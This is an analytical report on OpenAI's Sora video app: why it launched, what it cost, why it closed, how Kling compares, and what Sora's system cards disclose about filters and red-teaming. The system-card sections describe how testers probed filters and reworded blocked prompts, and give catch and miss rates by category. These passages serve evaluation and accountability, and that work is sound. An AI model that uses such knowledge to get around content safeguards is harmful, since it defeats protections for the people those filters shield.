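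The evidence that OpenAI expected to earn money soon is weaker. Its only plan for revenue at launch was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. OpenAI also blamed much of the harm that other apps do to users on how those apps make money. Dimson had seen this happen at Instagram, where he helped build the system that ranks posts. He said advertising gives a company a natural incentive to keep people scrolling, and that people who scroll mindlessly create less.

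Soon after the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from video generation, because people were making far more clips than expected and many were for tiny audiences. He told Stratechery that no advertising model could pay for a world in which people make memes for three friends. A video site pays little for a clip that somebody uploads and earns something each time it is watched, whereas the owner of a generator has to pay to make the clip before anyone watches it. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* repeats an estimate by Forbes of about $1.30 for a ten-second Sora clip. If we assume that advertising earns one cent per viewing, the clip would need 130 viewings to cover its cost, and would earn only three cents if three friends each watched it once.

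The behaviour the Sora team was proudest of therefore hurt the business, because every user who stopped watching and started creating cost OpenAI more and saw fewer places where an advertisement could go. Altman concluded that OpenAI would probably have to charge for each generation. He did not rule out advertising. He told a16z that he found advertisements "somewhat distasteful" but liked those on Instagram, which had shown him things he wanted and would never have searched for. He also thought OpenAI might some day share revenue with people who made popular videos.

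Windows Central suggested that OpenAI was buying market share and would find a sustainable business later. Consumer start-ups often do this, so the lack of a revenue plan doesn't rule out a commercial motive. But the suggestion is the writer's guess, and the company's statements fit it only partly. A firm that plans to lose money until it wins a market usually knows roughly how it will earn the money back. Altman seems to have started working that out after the app was released, and Peebles publicly called the economics "completely unsustainable" while the app was still expanding into new countries. It is reasonable to infer from what both men said that OpenAI wanted an audience and assumed it could solve the money problem afterwards, although no one at the company has said so.

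### Ambition and the fight for staff

Jin and Toonkel add a reason that OpenAI's executives did not offer, which is that Altman wanted OpenAI to be the company that used AI to reshape popular culture and entertainment. In early 2025, before Meta announced Vibes and months before the first cameo, he asked Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, to informally advise an OpenAI team working on a social network similar to X. This request is the best evidence that OpenAI had wanted a social product for some time and that Sora 2 gave it a suitable one.

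Altman, a former start-up investor, told Stratechery that OpenAI was in some sense betting on a series of start-ups inside the company, and gave Sora as an example. He said he would like to approve dozens of product ideas, but that OpenAI tried to pursue only a very small number. Former employees also described Sora to Jin and Toonkel as a start-up within a start-up, because the team kept its work closely guarded from the rest of OpenAI. An investor who expects most bets to fail and a few to pay enormously can sensibly fund a product with no clear way to make money. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) later explained the closure as a turn away from "experimental bets".

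Competition for researchers may have helped this project. In the spring of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers with very large offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that he felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something", and that the company was "recalibrating" pay, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Peebles briefly considered an offer from Meta but stayed after OpenAI gave him a raise. He soon took on more responsibility, overseeing both the training of the new model and the creation of the app.

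A company can retain researchers with money, but also by giving them a project to lead and the chips to run it. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team received, and some were surprised at how many went to the Sora team, since video earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. When a16z asked Altman why OpenAI was devoting scarce chips to Sora, he said it would use only a fraction of the company's computing power, though his host remarked that this was still a great deal in absolute terms.

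Jin and Toonkel don't say that OpenAI promised Peebles a bigger role, more chips or a public launch to make him stay, though the order of events they report may suggest it. He had worked on Sora since his first day at the company and was an obvious choice to lead its successor even without an offer from Meta. His departure in April 2026, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026), came weeks after OpenAI announced the closure. The timing fits the idea that the project had kept him there, but people often leave when their product is cancelled.

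The competition for staff probably made it harder to refuse Peebles resources for something Altman already wanted. Showing that it drove the launch would require evidence that other researchers whom Meta courted also got their own products, or that someone argued for the app as a way to compete for staff. No such evidence has come to light.

### Objections inside OpenAI

OpenAI's employees were divided when the company showed them the app in late September. According to Jin and Toonkel, some thought that a social app built around engagement would damage the company's brand. Others worried about the safety of letting the public make AI videos, even with guardrails. Jin and Toonkel don't say how many objected, how senior they were, or whether anyone proposed a delay.

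OpenAI replied to the first group in some detail in its launch post, which named doomscrolling, addiction, isolation and "RL-sloptimized feeds" as concerns. The last are feeds that a company has trained, by trial and reward, to serve whatever low-quality material keeps people watching. OpenAI said it wasn't optimising for time spent in the app. Users could tell the recommendation system in plain words what they wanted to see, and the app would periodically ask how they were feeling. By default, the feed favoured videos from people they knew and videos likely to inspire their own. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that the team also interrupted people who had watched several similar videos and suggested they make one. This was meant to do the reverse of casinos, which he had read are built with curves and without windows so that visitors never have to stop and decide anything.

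These measures address compulsive watching better than they protect the brand, because even a feed full of creative activity can look like rubbish to people who don't use it. OpenAI did keep Sora out of ChatGPT. Altman told Stratechery that this was because people tell ChatGPT their deepest problems, and a social feed beside those conversations might make them wonder whether they still should. The separation gave ChatGPT some protection, though Altman also said that the Sora logo had the same shape as ChatGPT's and that very few people had noticed.

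The employees who worried about safety got a less direct answer. OpenAI pointed to its likeness controls, filters and human moderators, but these employees were uneasy even though they knew the app would have guardrails. Peebles and Altman's argument about adaptation is more relevant to their objection. They argued that such videos are coming and that people had better see them early. Someone who accepts this could still ask why the first mass experience of the technology had to be a social network. Altman told a16z that part of the reason was that AI shouldn't be only about efficiency, and that there had to be "some fun and joy and delight along the way".

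The staff had the app for about a week before the public did. That was long enough to find faults but left very little time to reconsider the launch. Neither OpenAI nor Jin and Toonkel mention any change the company made in response to the objections.

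## What did the Sora app cost, and why did OpenAI close it?

The two published figures for Sora's cost differ by a factor of about fifteen. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI was spending nearly $15 million a day on the app. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the app had been losing about $1 million a day. Forbes estimated total spending when Sora was near its most popular, while the Journal's figure is a loss and apparently dates from after half the users had left. OpenAI has not published its own figure.

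### The $15 million estimate

Forbes started from a single ten-second clip. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that each clip took about 40 minutes of chip time, for example ten minutes on four chips at once. He put the rent of a chip at just under $2 an hour, according to the passage that Windows Central quotes. Forty minutes is two-thirds of an hour, which gives about $1.30 a clip. Forbes then took 4.5 million users and supposed that a quarter of them made ten clips a day:

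4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 ≈ 11.3 million clips a day

11.3 million × $1.30 ≈ $14.7 million a day

The number of users is the weakest part of Forbes' estimate. Particle.news' *Sora's Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate* traces it to Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales, and describes it as a count of downloads by the end of October. Downloads overstate use, because many people try an app once and never return. Appfigures' later monthly estimates also add up to only about 3 million downloads by that date. But Sahai, who had access to the real numbers, spoke that autumn of almost seven million generations a day. At $1.30 each, those would have cost about $9 million a day. Forbes probably overstated the number of clips, though by less than the error in the user count would suggest.

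Forbes's estimate of the cost per clip is also a guess, and Forbes called its calculation "back-of-napkin math". OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip and $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro. Forbes thought the $1 price fitted its estimate if OpenAI was not yet adding a profit margin. But a company trying to attract developers may sell below cost, so we can't tell from the price what OpenAI spent.

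### How the $1 million figure fits

The Journal's figure came from one unnamed person. According to Kotaku, the Journal reported that Sora peaked at a million daily users and later fell below 500,000. If a clip still cost $1.30, and we ignore revenue, the loss works out as follows:

$1 million ÷ $1.30 ≈ 770,000 clips a day

770,000 clips ÷ 500,000 users ≈ 1.5 clips per user per day

That is a believable average for an app in which many people only watch. Forbes assumed that a quarter of users made ten clips each and the rest made none, which averages 2.5 clips per user. It therefore assumed nine times as many users and about 1.6 times as many clips per user, which together explain almost all of the fifteenfold difference. Both cost figures can be roughly right for their own dates even if the cost of a clip didn't change.

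The true average would be higher than 1.5 if OpenAI had found cheaper ways to generate video by then, because the same loss would have paid for more clips. It would be lower if the loss also included salaries, moderation or idle chips. Revenue from the app, about $12,000 a day in January, hardly affects the estimate.

Some articles mix figures from different dates. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) compares a cost of $15 million a day with total earnings of $1.4 million. The cost is an estimate from near the app's peak, and the earnings figure was two months old when the article appeared.

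### Downloads, users and revenue

Appfigures' estimates cover both the iPhone and Android versions:

| Month | Downloads | In-app purchases |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million | not reported |
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | not reported |
| November 2025 | 3.2 to 3.3 million | not reported |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | $540,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | $367,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | not reported |

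Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives the downloads up to January, and iAfrica gives the February figure and the slightly higher one for November. Such estimates are rough. For example, Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, put December downloads at just over 3 million, well above Appfigures' number.

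The November peak probably makes interest in Sora look more durable than it was. OpenAI had just stopped requiring invitations in four countries and released the Android version, so many people could get the app for the first time that month. The decline continued even after OpenAI opened the app in ten Latin American countries in December. By the end of February, people had downloaded Sora about 10.7 million times. If fewer than 500,000 still used it daily, that was less than one daily user for every twenty downloads.

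Both published revenue totals come from Appfigures, but they cover different periods. Users had spent $1.4 million by late January 2026, including $1.1 million in the United States, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. iAfrica reported a lifetime total of $2.1 million when OpenAI announced the closure in March. The extra $700,000 is about what two more months of spending at January's rate would have added.

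Both totals count only purchases inside the app, not developers' payments or ChatGPT subscriptions, so the $2.1 million understates what Sora earned. It is hard to say how much subscription revenue to credit to Sora, because subscribers also get everything else in ChatGPT. Still, $2.1 million is a very small sum for an app with ten million downloads, and equals about two days of the loss the Journal reported.

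OpenAI's prices made it hard to earn more. In late October 2025 the company limited users to 30 free videos a day and began selling roughly ten more for $4, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Is Reportedly Burning a Ludicrous Amount of Cash on Sora*. That is about 40 cents a clip, less than a third of the estimated cost of $1.30, before Apple or Google took a share. By the same estimate, a user who made all 30 free videos cost OpenAI $39 a day. Peebles warned at the time that the company would have to reduce the free allowance as the app grew because it would not have enough chips.

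### What else OpenAI could do with the chips

A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $13 billion in revenue that Windows Central attributed to OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI could therefore have afforded to keep Sora open. The stronger reason to close it was that Sora used chips the company could have used for something else.

At Mathivanan's price, $1 million rents about 500,000 hours of chip time, or roughly 21,000 chips running for a full day. Suppose OpenAI could use the same chips to serve paying programmers, and each hour cost $2 and brought in $3. Sora would then cost the company $1 million in direct losses and $500,000 in lost profit. Even if Sora had broken even, OpenAI would have earned more by closing it and serving the programmers. The lost profit matters most when a company can't buy more chips, as Peebles's warning suggests was the case.

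OpenAI's actions fit this explanation. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, the company cancelled training runs for new video models and moved the computing power to coding, business software and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also reversed its plan to put video generation inside ChatGPT, as Field reported. The cancellations left Sora without a successor while Google and several Chinese companies kept improving their models. That would have made it even harder to win back the users the app was already losing.

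OpenAI decided to end the developer interface as well as the app, although developers paid for each clip. If the free clips had been the only problem, it could have charged for every video, or closed the app and kept selling clips to developers. The developer price may have been below cost, or OpenAI may have wanted the chips and staff for other work even if developers' payments covered the cost of their clips.

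The company was also expected to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that unprofitable, energy-intensive products were bound to be cut first before a possible share sale, and noted that OpenAI retreated from handling purchases in its shopping service on the same day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) described the closure as part of an effort to simplify the company's products. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to drop a shrinking, loss-making app, but the connection is Axios' interpretation, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason. The shortage of chips would have been enough to explain the decision.

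### Did safety or copyright trouble cause the closure?

Sora had caused alarm over deepfakes and angered Hollywood, and many reports of the closure mentioned both. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) put the deepfake concerns in its headline. The Journal's reporting gives some support to the idea that OpenAI closed the app because it could not make it safe or legal. The Decoder's summary of that reporting lists copyright problems and employees' fears for OpenAI's brand alongside the falling number of users.

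Other evidence makes it less likely that OpenAI closed the app over safety or copyright. The day before announcing the closure, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards under which users could make videos from photos of family and friends. It is unlikely to have presented that as an improvement if it had just decided that the risk to real people was unacceptable. The copyright position was also better in at least one respect, because Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, an agreement that ended with the closure. OpenAI also kept the developer interface open for another five months after the app closed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because developers had stricter rules and could not make videos of real people at all.

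Copyright may have contributed indirectly to the closure by driving users away. In the first days, people made clips of SpongeBob, Pikachu and other famous characters. OpenAI then tightened its filters. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media reported in *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* that users were complaining they could hardly generate anything without an error message.

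Downloads kept rising for more than a month after OpenAI tightened the filters, but they count only new users, so they can't show whether such users left. Nobody has published a survey of why people stopped using Sora, and an app built around a novelty could have lost them even without filters. Copyright trouble may have helped make Sora unpopular enough to close, but there is no public evidence that a particular lawsuit, safety finding or regulator's order led to the decision.

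### The talks about a revival

OpenAI's talks with Peebles's new company in October 2026 also suggest that OpenAI objected more to the cost of running Sora than to the model itself. The startup had first planned to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. Getting Sora would save it much of that work. AI companies rarely let outsiders have a trained model, but as 智东西 points out, Peebles led the team that built Sora and already knows how it works.

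If the startup also supplied the chips, OpenAI could profit from Sora through its shares in the startup without giving up computing power. The customers would be film-makers with budgets rather than people making free clips for their friends.

Neither company had commented when 智东西 published its account on 13 October. Later that month, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described the startup as a new AI film company. These October reports are the latest available, and they describe negotiations, not a signed agreement.

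By then OpenAI was also adding side projects again. 智东西 reports that it had restarted work on robots, was pursuing an expensive personal device, and had hired a co-founder of Patreon, a site where fans pay artists, to lead a division for creators. The focus OpenAI cited in March did not last long as a general policy. But Sora stayed closed, which makes sense if its need for chips was the main objection. The Information describes it as one of several "server-intensive" side projects that OpenAI cut.

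### Kling, a video generator with paying customers

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, has had more success selling AI video. Its generator, Kling, appeared in 2024 while Sora was still a preview. Gai Kun, who leads Kling, thought foreign companies would not have a commercial product ready soon and hurried to release Kling, according to the Chinese business news site 界面新闻 (*估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持*, 2026).

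In December 2025 Kling earned more than $20 million, according to TecStudio's *OpenAI encerra Sora enquanto Kling avança em plano de IPO* (2026). Sora's in-app purchases peaked that month at $540,000, about one thirty-seventh as much. Including the ChatGPT subscription revenue attributable to Sora would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

The two products had different customers. Kling's revenue comes from companies that build the model into their own software and from professionals who pay for subscriptions, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026). By June 2026 Kling had nearly 50,000 business customers, and 界面新闻 lists its main sources of income as online shopping, short dramas, film and advertising. Kuaishou designed the newest version, Kling 4.0, for such work. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and lets users specify how several frames should look, according to a transcript of the company's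 November earnings call, ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

These customers also judge the price differently. An advertising agency compares a generated shot with the cost of filming it, and may pay for several attempts if the result is close to what it needs. Somebody making a joke for three friends compares it with a photo or a text message, which costs nothing. Kling could therefore charge for regular use, whereas Sora gave away 30 clips a day and sold extra ones, probably for less than they cost to generate. Kling seems to have gained little from Sora's closure. Its weekly phone users rose by only about 4% after the announcement, according to Sensor Tower data cited by TecStudio. This fits the view that most of Sora's users were not looking for a professional tool, although the figure excludes people who use Kling on a computer.

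Kling has paying customers but is not yet profitable. In 2025 it had revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan (about $165 million) and a net loss of 1.9 billion, so it spent roughly 2.7 yuan for every yuan it earned. Its revenue grew quickly in 2026, to more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter and more than 850 million in the second. DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* reports that brokers expected no growth in the third quarter, and describes strong competition from ByteDance's video model, Seedance.

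Kuaishou did not publish Kling's revenue for that third quarter. Its chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said sales had increased after the release of Kling 4.0, according to 凤凰网's *快手三季度由盈转亏* (2026). But the full release came on 15 October, after the quarter ended, so his remark doesn't show whether the brokers were wrong.

Research costs at Kuaishou, Kling's parent company, rose 41.9% in the third quarter, mainly because of Kling, and the company lost 960 million yuan ($144 million), according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Falling advertising and live-streaming income also contributed to the loss. Kuaishou has kept investing where OpenAI stopped. One likely reason is that video is Kuaishou's main business, while OpenAI had more valuable uses for its chips in coding and business software.

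Outside investors now carry some of the cost. They agreed in July to put up to $3 billion into Kling at a valuation of $18 billion, and the deal closed on 30 October with Kuaishou keeping about 68%. DoNews reports that Kling plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, and Bloomberg, as cited by TecStudio, reported that Kling had chosen banks for a share sale that could raise at least $1 billion. If Kling has not listed by 30 October 2031, the investors can demand their money back with 8% simple interest a year. That guarantee makes the $18 billion valuation weaker evidence that they are confident in Kling's profits.

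## What do the system cards reveal about the decision to launch?

OpenAI published a system card for each version of Sora on its launch day (9 December 2024 and 30 September 2025). The cards describe the limits the company placed on the product and some of the tests it ran. They contain very little about why OpenAI considered either version ready. Neither card specifies a test result that would have delayed the launch or identifies who approved it.

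The 2024 card is far more detailed, even though Sora 2 was arguably the riskier product. It made more realistic videos, added speech and sound, and let users put consenting friends into invented scenes.

### The filters, from prompt to human review

In the first Sora, a request had to pass several filters before the model made anything. OpenAI checked the text against lists of blocked words and ran it through a moderation classifier that it also offers to outside developers. An adapted GPT model checked for harder cases, such as attempts to deceive or to use other people's characters. It examined the text and any uploaded picture together, since the two can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. The software that removed public figures' names from prompts also replaced brands with generic descriptions.

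OpenAI also compared each uploaded file with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and reported confirmed matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. It used one classifier to look for new material of this kind and another to estimate whether a picture showed someone under 18. OpenAI refused to animate realistic pictures of children.

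After the model made a video, classifiers for nudity, minors, violence and misuse of likeness could block it before the user saw it. The child-safety check sampled only two frames per second and the election check only one, so both could miss something that appeared for a fraction of a second. OpenAI gave no sampling rate for Sora 2.

Human reviewers came last, checking possible child-safety violations and watching for patterns of misuse. OpenAI could remove a video or penalise the person who made it, and that person could then object.

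OpenAI kept this order for Sora 2. It extended the automatic checks to sound and to users' comments because the product was now also a social network.

### What OpenAI tested in 2024

OpenAI thanked by name 20 of the outside red teamers who tested the first Sora, along with the company Scale AI. The testers tried harmful prompts, uploads and the editing tools, which could extend or blend clips. Over many attempts, they learned which words set off the filters and found other ways to ask. Earlier that year, testers had tried a version without the product's filters.

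Since testing continued into December and sales began on the 9th, OpenAI had at most about a week to act on the last findings before launch. The card also has a disclaimer that taking part in the testing "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". The testers could influence the filters, but nothing in the card suggests they influenced whether or when to launch.

OpenAI tested its filters for nudity and suggestive content on about 200 rule-breaking samples. The checks on prompts and uploads stopped 97.25% of them, and the output check raised the total to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample. The filters missed only about five samples in all, so the true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%.

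The filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, so about one in nine of the requests it blocked was acceptable. OpenAI tested it on about 500 synthetic prompts generated with GPT-4. A language model may recognise a request written by another model more easily than one that a person has reworded after two failed attempts.

The test of the under-18 classifier was the largest, with 4,974 images. OpenAI printed the counts as well as the percentages, so anyone can redo the sums:

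| Type of image | Images | Classified as a real child | Correct, from the counts | Correct, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the percentages for realistic and fictitious adults. The overall recall and precision are unaffected and match the counts. But the printed rate implies that the classifier mistook one real adult in 139 for a child, when it mistook one in 38.

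Without the fictitious images, precision would have been about 98% instead of 81%. OpenAI also acknowledged that age classifiers can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, but it published no results by group.

OpenAI later built a similar classifier for still images and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. According to the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the classifier recognised 97% of realistic children but only 77.6% of realistic adults. An adult who uploaded a photo of themselves therefore had a considerable chance of facing restrictions meant for children.

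In the first Sora, OpenAI rejected an upload if its classifier found a real child in it. Sora 2 admitted teenagers and their cameos, so detecting a possible minor instead led to stricter filters on whatever the user made from the upload. If the classifier missed a child, the video got the looser filters meant for adults. OpenAI published no new error rates for this use and referred readers to the 2024 card for details of its filters against child sexual abuse material. It also promised stricter limits for users who might be under 18, but listed age prediction among the features it was still working on.

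### How OpenAI tested Sora 2

OpenAI's internal red teamers looked for new dangers in Sora 2 and helped the company choose safeguards. External testers from its Red Team Network, a pool of vetted specialists, then tried to get past those safeguards and suggested improvements.

OpenAI turned the red teamers' prompts into an automatic test of its filters. It sorted the prompts by use and policy area, then ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing. OpenAI graded the resulting videos, then compared the filters' decisions about them with its grades.

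The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's. The last two convert them into mistakes.

| Category | Violating videos caught | Harmless videos allowed | Missed per 10,000 violating | Blocked per 10,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 396 | 380 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 160 | 240 |
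| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 30 | 540 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 490 | 300 |
| Violative political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 448 | 133 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 318 | 89 |

Small percentages become large numbers in a popular app. At the rates in the first row, the filters would miss 396 of 10,000 violating videos:

10,000 × (1 − 0.9604) = 396

If people made 10 million harmless requests, the filters would wrongly block 380,000 of them:

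10,000,000 × (1 − 0.9620) = 380,000

Ten million is about a day and a half of Sora's output at the volume Sahai reported in autumn 2025.

With sexual content, the filters were better at both catching violations and allowing harmless clips when a video used someone's likeness. A stricter threshold alone would normally catch more violations but also block more harmless clips. OpenAI applied additional classifiers to videos of real people, which may explain the result, but the two sets of prompts could also have differed in difficulty. The card lists no sample sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is chance.

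The results also don't show whether OpenAI's filters improved between the two versions. The 2024 recall for nudity, 97.59%, falls between the two figures for Sora 2, but the company had since changed both the test prompts and the product.

### Why the rates may differ in real use

Red teamers write prompts to find weaknesses, so even the harmless requests in their tests tend to be close to breaking a rule. Most people ask for something like a dog on a skateboard, which a filter can easily approve. The over-refusal rate should therefore be lower in ordinary use than in the test, so 380,000 is probably too high.

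Recall is harder to predict. Many people who break the rules have less skill or patience than a professional tester, but they can copy prompts that have worked for others.

OpenAI's tests of its image generator suggest how much the choice of prompts matters. OpenAI ran the same filters on red teamers' prompts and on prompts meant to resemble everyday use. The filters wrongly blocked 5.9% of harmless requests in the first set and 0.4% in the second, but they missed 4.5% of violations in the first set and 7.1% in the second. If Sora 2's rates changed in the same proportions, its filters would wrongly block about 26,000 of the 10 million harmless requests but miss about 625 of the 10,000 violating videos. This is only an illustration, because filters may fail differently on images and videos, and the second set of prompts was still a test rather than actual use.

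Two later image cards show how much results can change for a single model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that 27 of 3,112 images made from adversarial prompts, or 0.9%, broke the rules and escaped the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* includes the older model for comparison and lists its rate as 1.64%, nearly double the earlier figure. OpenAI may have changed the filters as well as the prompts in between. In the later card, the company warned that its findings applied to a fixed set of prompts and to the configurations it had tested.

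The number of harmful videos that users see also depends on how often the model makes one in the first place:

share of attempts that succeed = share that produce a violating result × share the filters miss

OpenAI reported that 22.0% of the images ChatGPT Images 2.0 made in its standard mode broke the rules and that the filters missed 3.9% of those, so about 0.9% of attempts succeeded. In the slower "thinking" mode, the filters missed 12.5% of violating images, but only 6.7% of images broke the rules because the model had already turned many harmful requests into safe pictures. About 0.8% of attempts succeeded in this mode, which made it slightly safer overall.

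For Sora 2, OpenAI published only the share of harmful test videos that the filters missed. It generated those videos with the helpful-only model, so the results don't show how often the public version made harmful videos. The figures also may not fully count what the prompt filter blocked, since OpenAI labelled them "at output" and mentioned only checks on frames, captions and sound. In the image test, the prompt filter caught 60 of the 685 violating images that the image filter had missed. If Sora 2's figures exclude the prompt filter, the complete system was safer than the table suggests.

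### What OpenAI left out of the Sora 2 card

The most important omission is any minimum catch rate required for launch. The filters caught 95.10% of violent videos in the test, and OpenAI launched. Readers can't tell whether it would also have launched at 90%, or whether anyone had set a minimum before seeing the results. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, does call for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard against those risks.

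Red teamers tested youth safety, the use of likenesses and general wrongdoing, but OpenAI published no separate results for these. It reported blocking text requests for videos of public figures but did not give the share that got through. The only likeness result concerns sexual content, so readers cannot estimate how well Sora 2 would have stopped a fake video of a politician taking a bribe.

The Sora 2 system card does not address copyright. In 2024, OpenAI described a filter for other people's content, a rule against infringing intellectual property, and changes to prompts that asked for a living artist's style. The Sora 2 card mentions none of these and reports no tests involving famous characters, which users began generating within days of the launch.

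OpenAI also gave no rule for people who have died. It blocked videos of real people who had not consented by recording a cameo, which a dead person can't do. But the card does not make clear whether the block covered the dead, or whether OpenAI treated a dead celebrity as a public figure.

OpenAI also did not say how many red teamers it used, which countries they were from, when they worked or how many videos they made. These details help outsiders judge how thorough the search was, though they matter less than a pass mark, because a small group of skilled testers can find more than a large careless one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes better reporting of AI tests, in which developers give a timeline, explain whether they tested a different version from the one they released, and address the risk that they published only some results. OpenAI disclosed its use of the helpful-only model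 but did not give a timeline or mention unpublished tests.

A card written for launch day can't include results from public use, but OpenAI could have added them later, as it has published updates and addenda to the cards for several of its language models. It promised in the card to track how well its measures worked, and it later added a note to the card's introductory page saying that the product had closed. The card itself has no figures from the months between the launch and the closure.

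### What happened to the persuasion assessment

In 2024 OpenAI assessed Sora under an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. That version covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting on their own, and persuasion. It required OpenAI to rate each risk from "low" to "critical" and release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

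OpenAI found no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in the first three areas. It acknowledged that videos could persuade people through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking someone into giving away information or access). It listed safeguards, including limits on public figures' likenesses and ways to identify a video's origin, but gave no rating for persuasion, the one score that would have shown how it applied its formal launch rule to Sora. If OpenAI rated persuasion at all, the launch implies that the rating was "medium" or lower.

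The Sora 2 card has no such assessment. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, five months before the launch. The new version covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse as replacements for the assessment.

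Critics objected to the removal at the time. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now consider it a matter for society and regulators. The change is defensible for a policy about catastrophes, since one fake video is unlikely to injure thousands of people. But it left the most likely harms of a video generator, such as fraud or a humiliating fake of a private person, outside OpenAI's most formal process for deciding whether to launch. OpenAI still had filters and usage rules for these harms.

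Sora 2's filter test does cover political persuasion, and the filters recognised 95.52% of the political videos that broke OpenAI's rules. The older assessment instead concerned how much a realistic video could mislead people, which depends partly on whether viewers know it's fake.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework but still tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so the removal doesn't explain why Sora 2's card omits the framework entirely. For its image generator in March 2025, OpenAI included a footnote explaining that the launch had not required new tests under the framework. In April 2026 it tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 for biological risk, and an expert found that a few of the pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it would use for a high-risk model.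 Sora 2's card reports no test under the framework and doesn't explain why, though the model may have posed no comparable danger.

OpenAI returned to the subject under another name in May 2026, after the Sora app had closed. It says its Frontier Governance Framework, a document about its legal obligations, covers "harmful manipulation".

### Were the cards meant to justify the launch?

A fair defence of OpenAI is that a system card explains a product's risks and safeguards, and that the company never presented it as a record of the decision to launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site that hosts its recent cards, says their purpose is to share the technical work that makes its systems safe. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for rules that software can read and enforce, describes system cards as summaries of risks, safeguards and test results that set no binding rules for deployment.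 On this view, the absence of revenue forecasts or competitors' release dates from the Sora cards is not suspicious.

OpenAI also disclosed more than most of its competitors. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, includes an audit of the public documents for 14 image and video generators. Five, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the nine with cards, only the two Sora models had sections on child safety. The audit gives both the same credit, which overstates Sora 2's disclosure, since only the 2024 card has figures for the child classifier. The audit covers only documents, so a company with no card may still have good filters.

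Greater openness has drawbacks too. Outsiders could find the swapped percentages in the 2024 card only because OpenAI had printed the counts. *Position* also points out that information about safeguards can help offenders find the models with the weakest ones. That is a good reason to withhold a list of blocked words or a prompt that defeats a filter, but a weaker reason to withhold a minimum recall rate, because OpenAI had already published the rates the filters achieved.

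OpenAI has promised to explain some of its launches, which is the harder problem for the defence. In its 2025 framework, it committed to publishing "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, along with anything else about the model that was decisive. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

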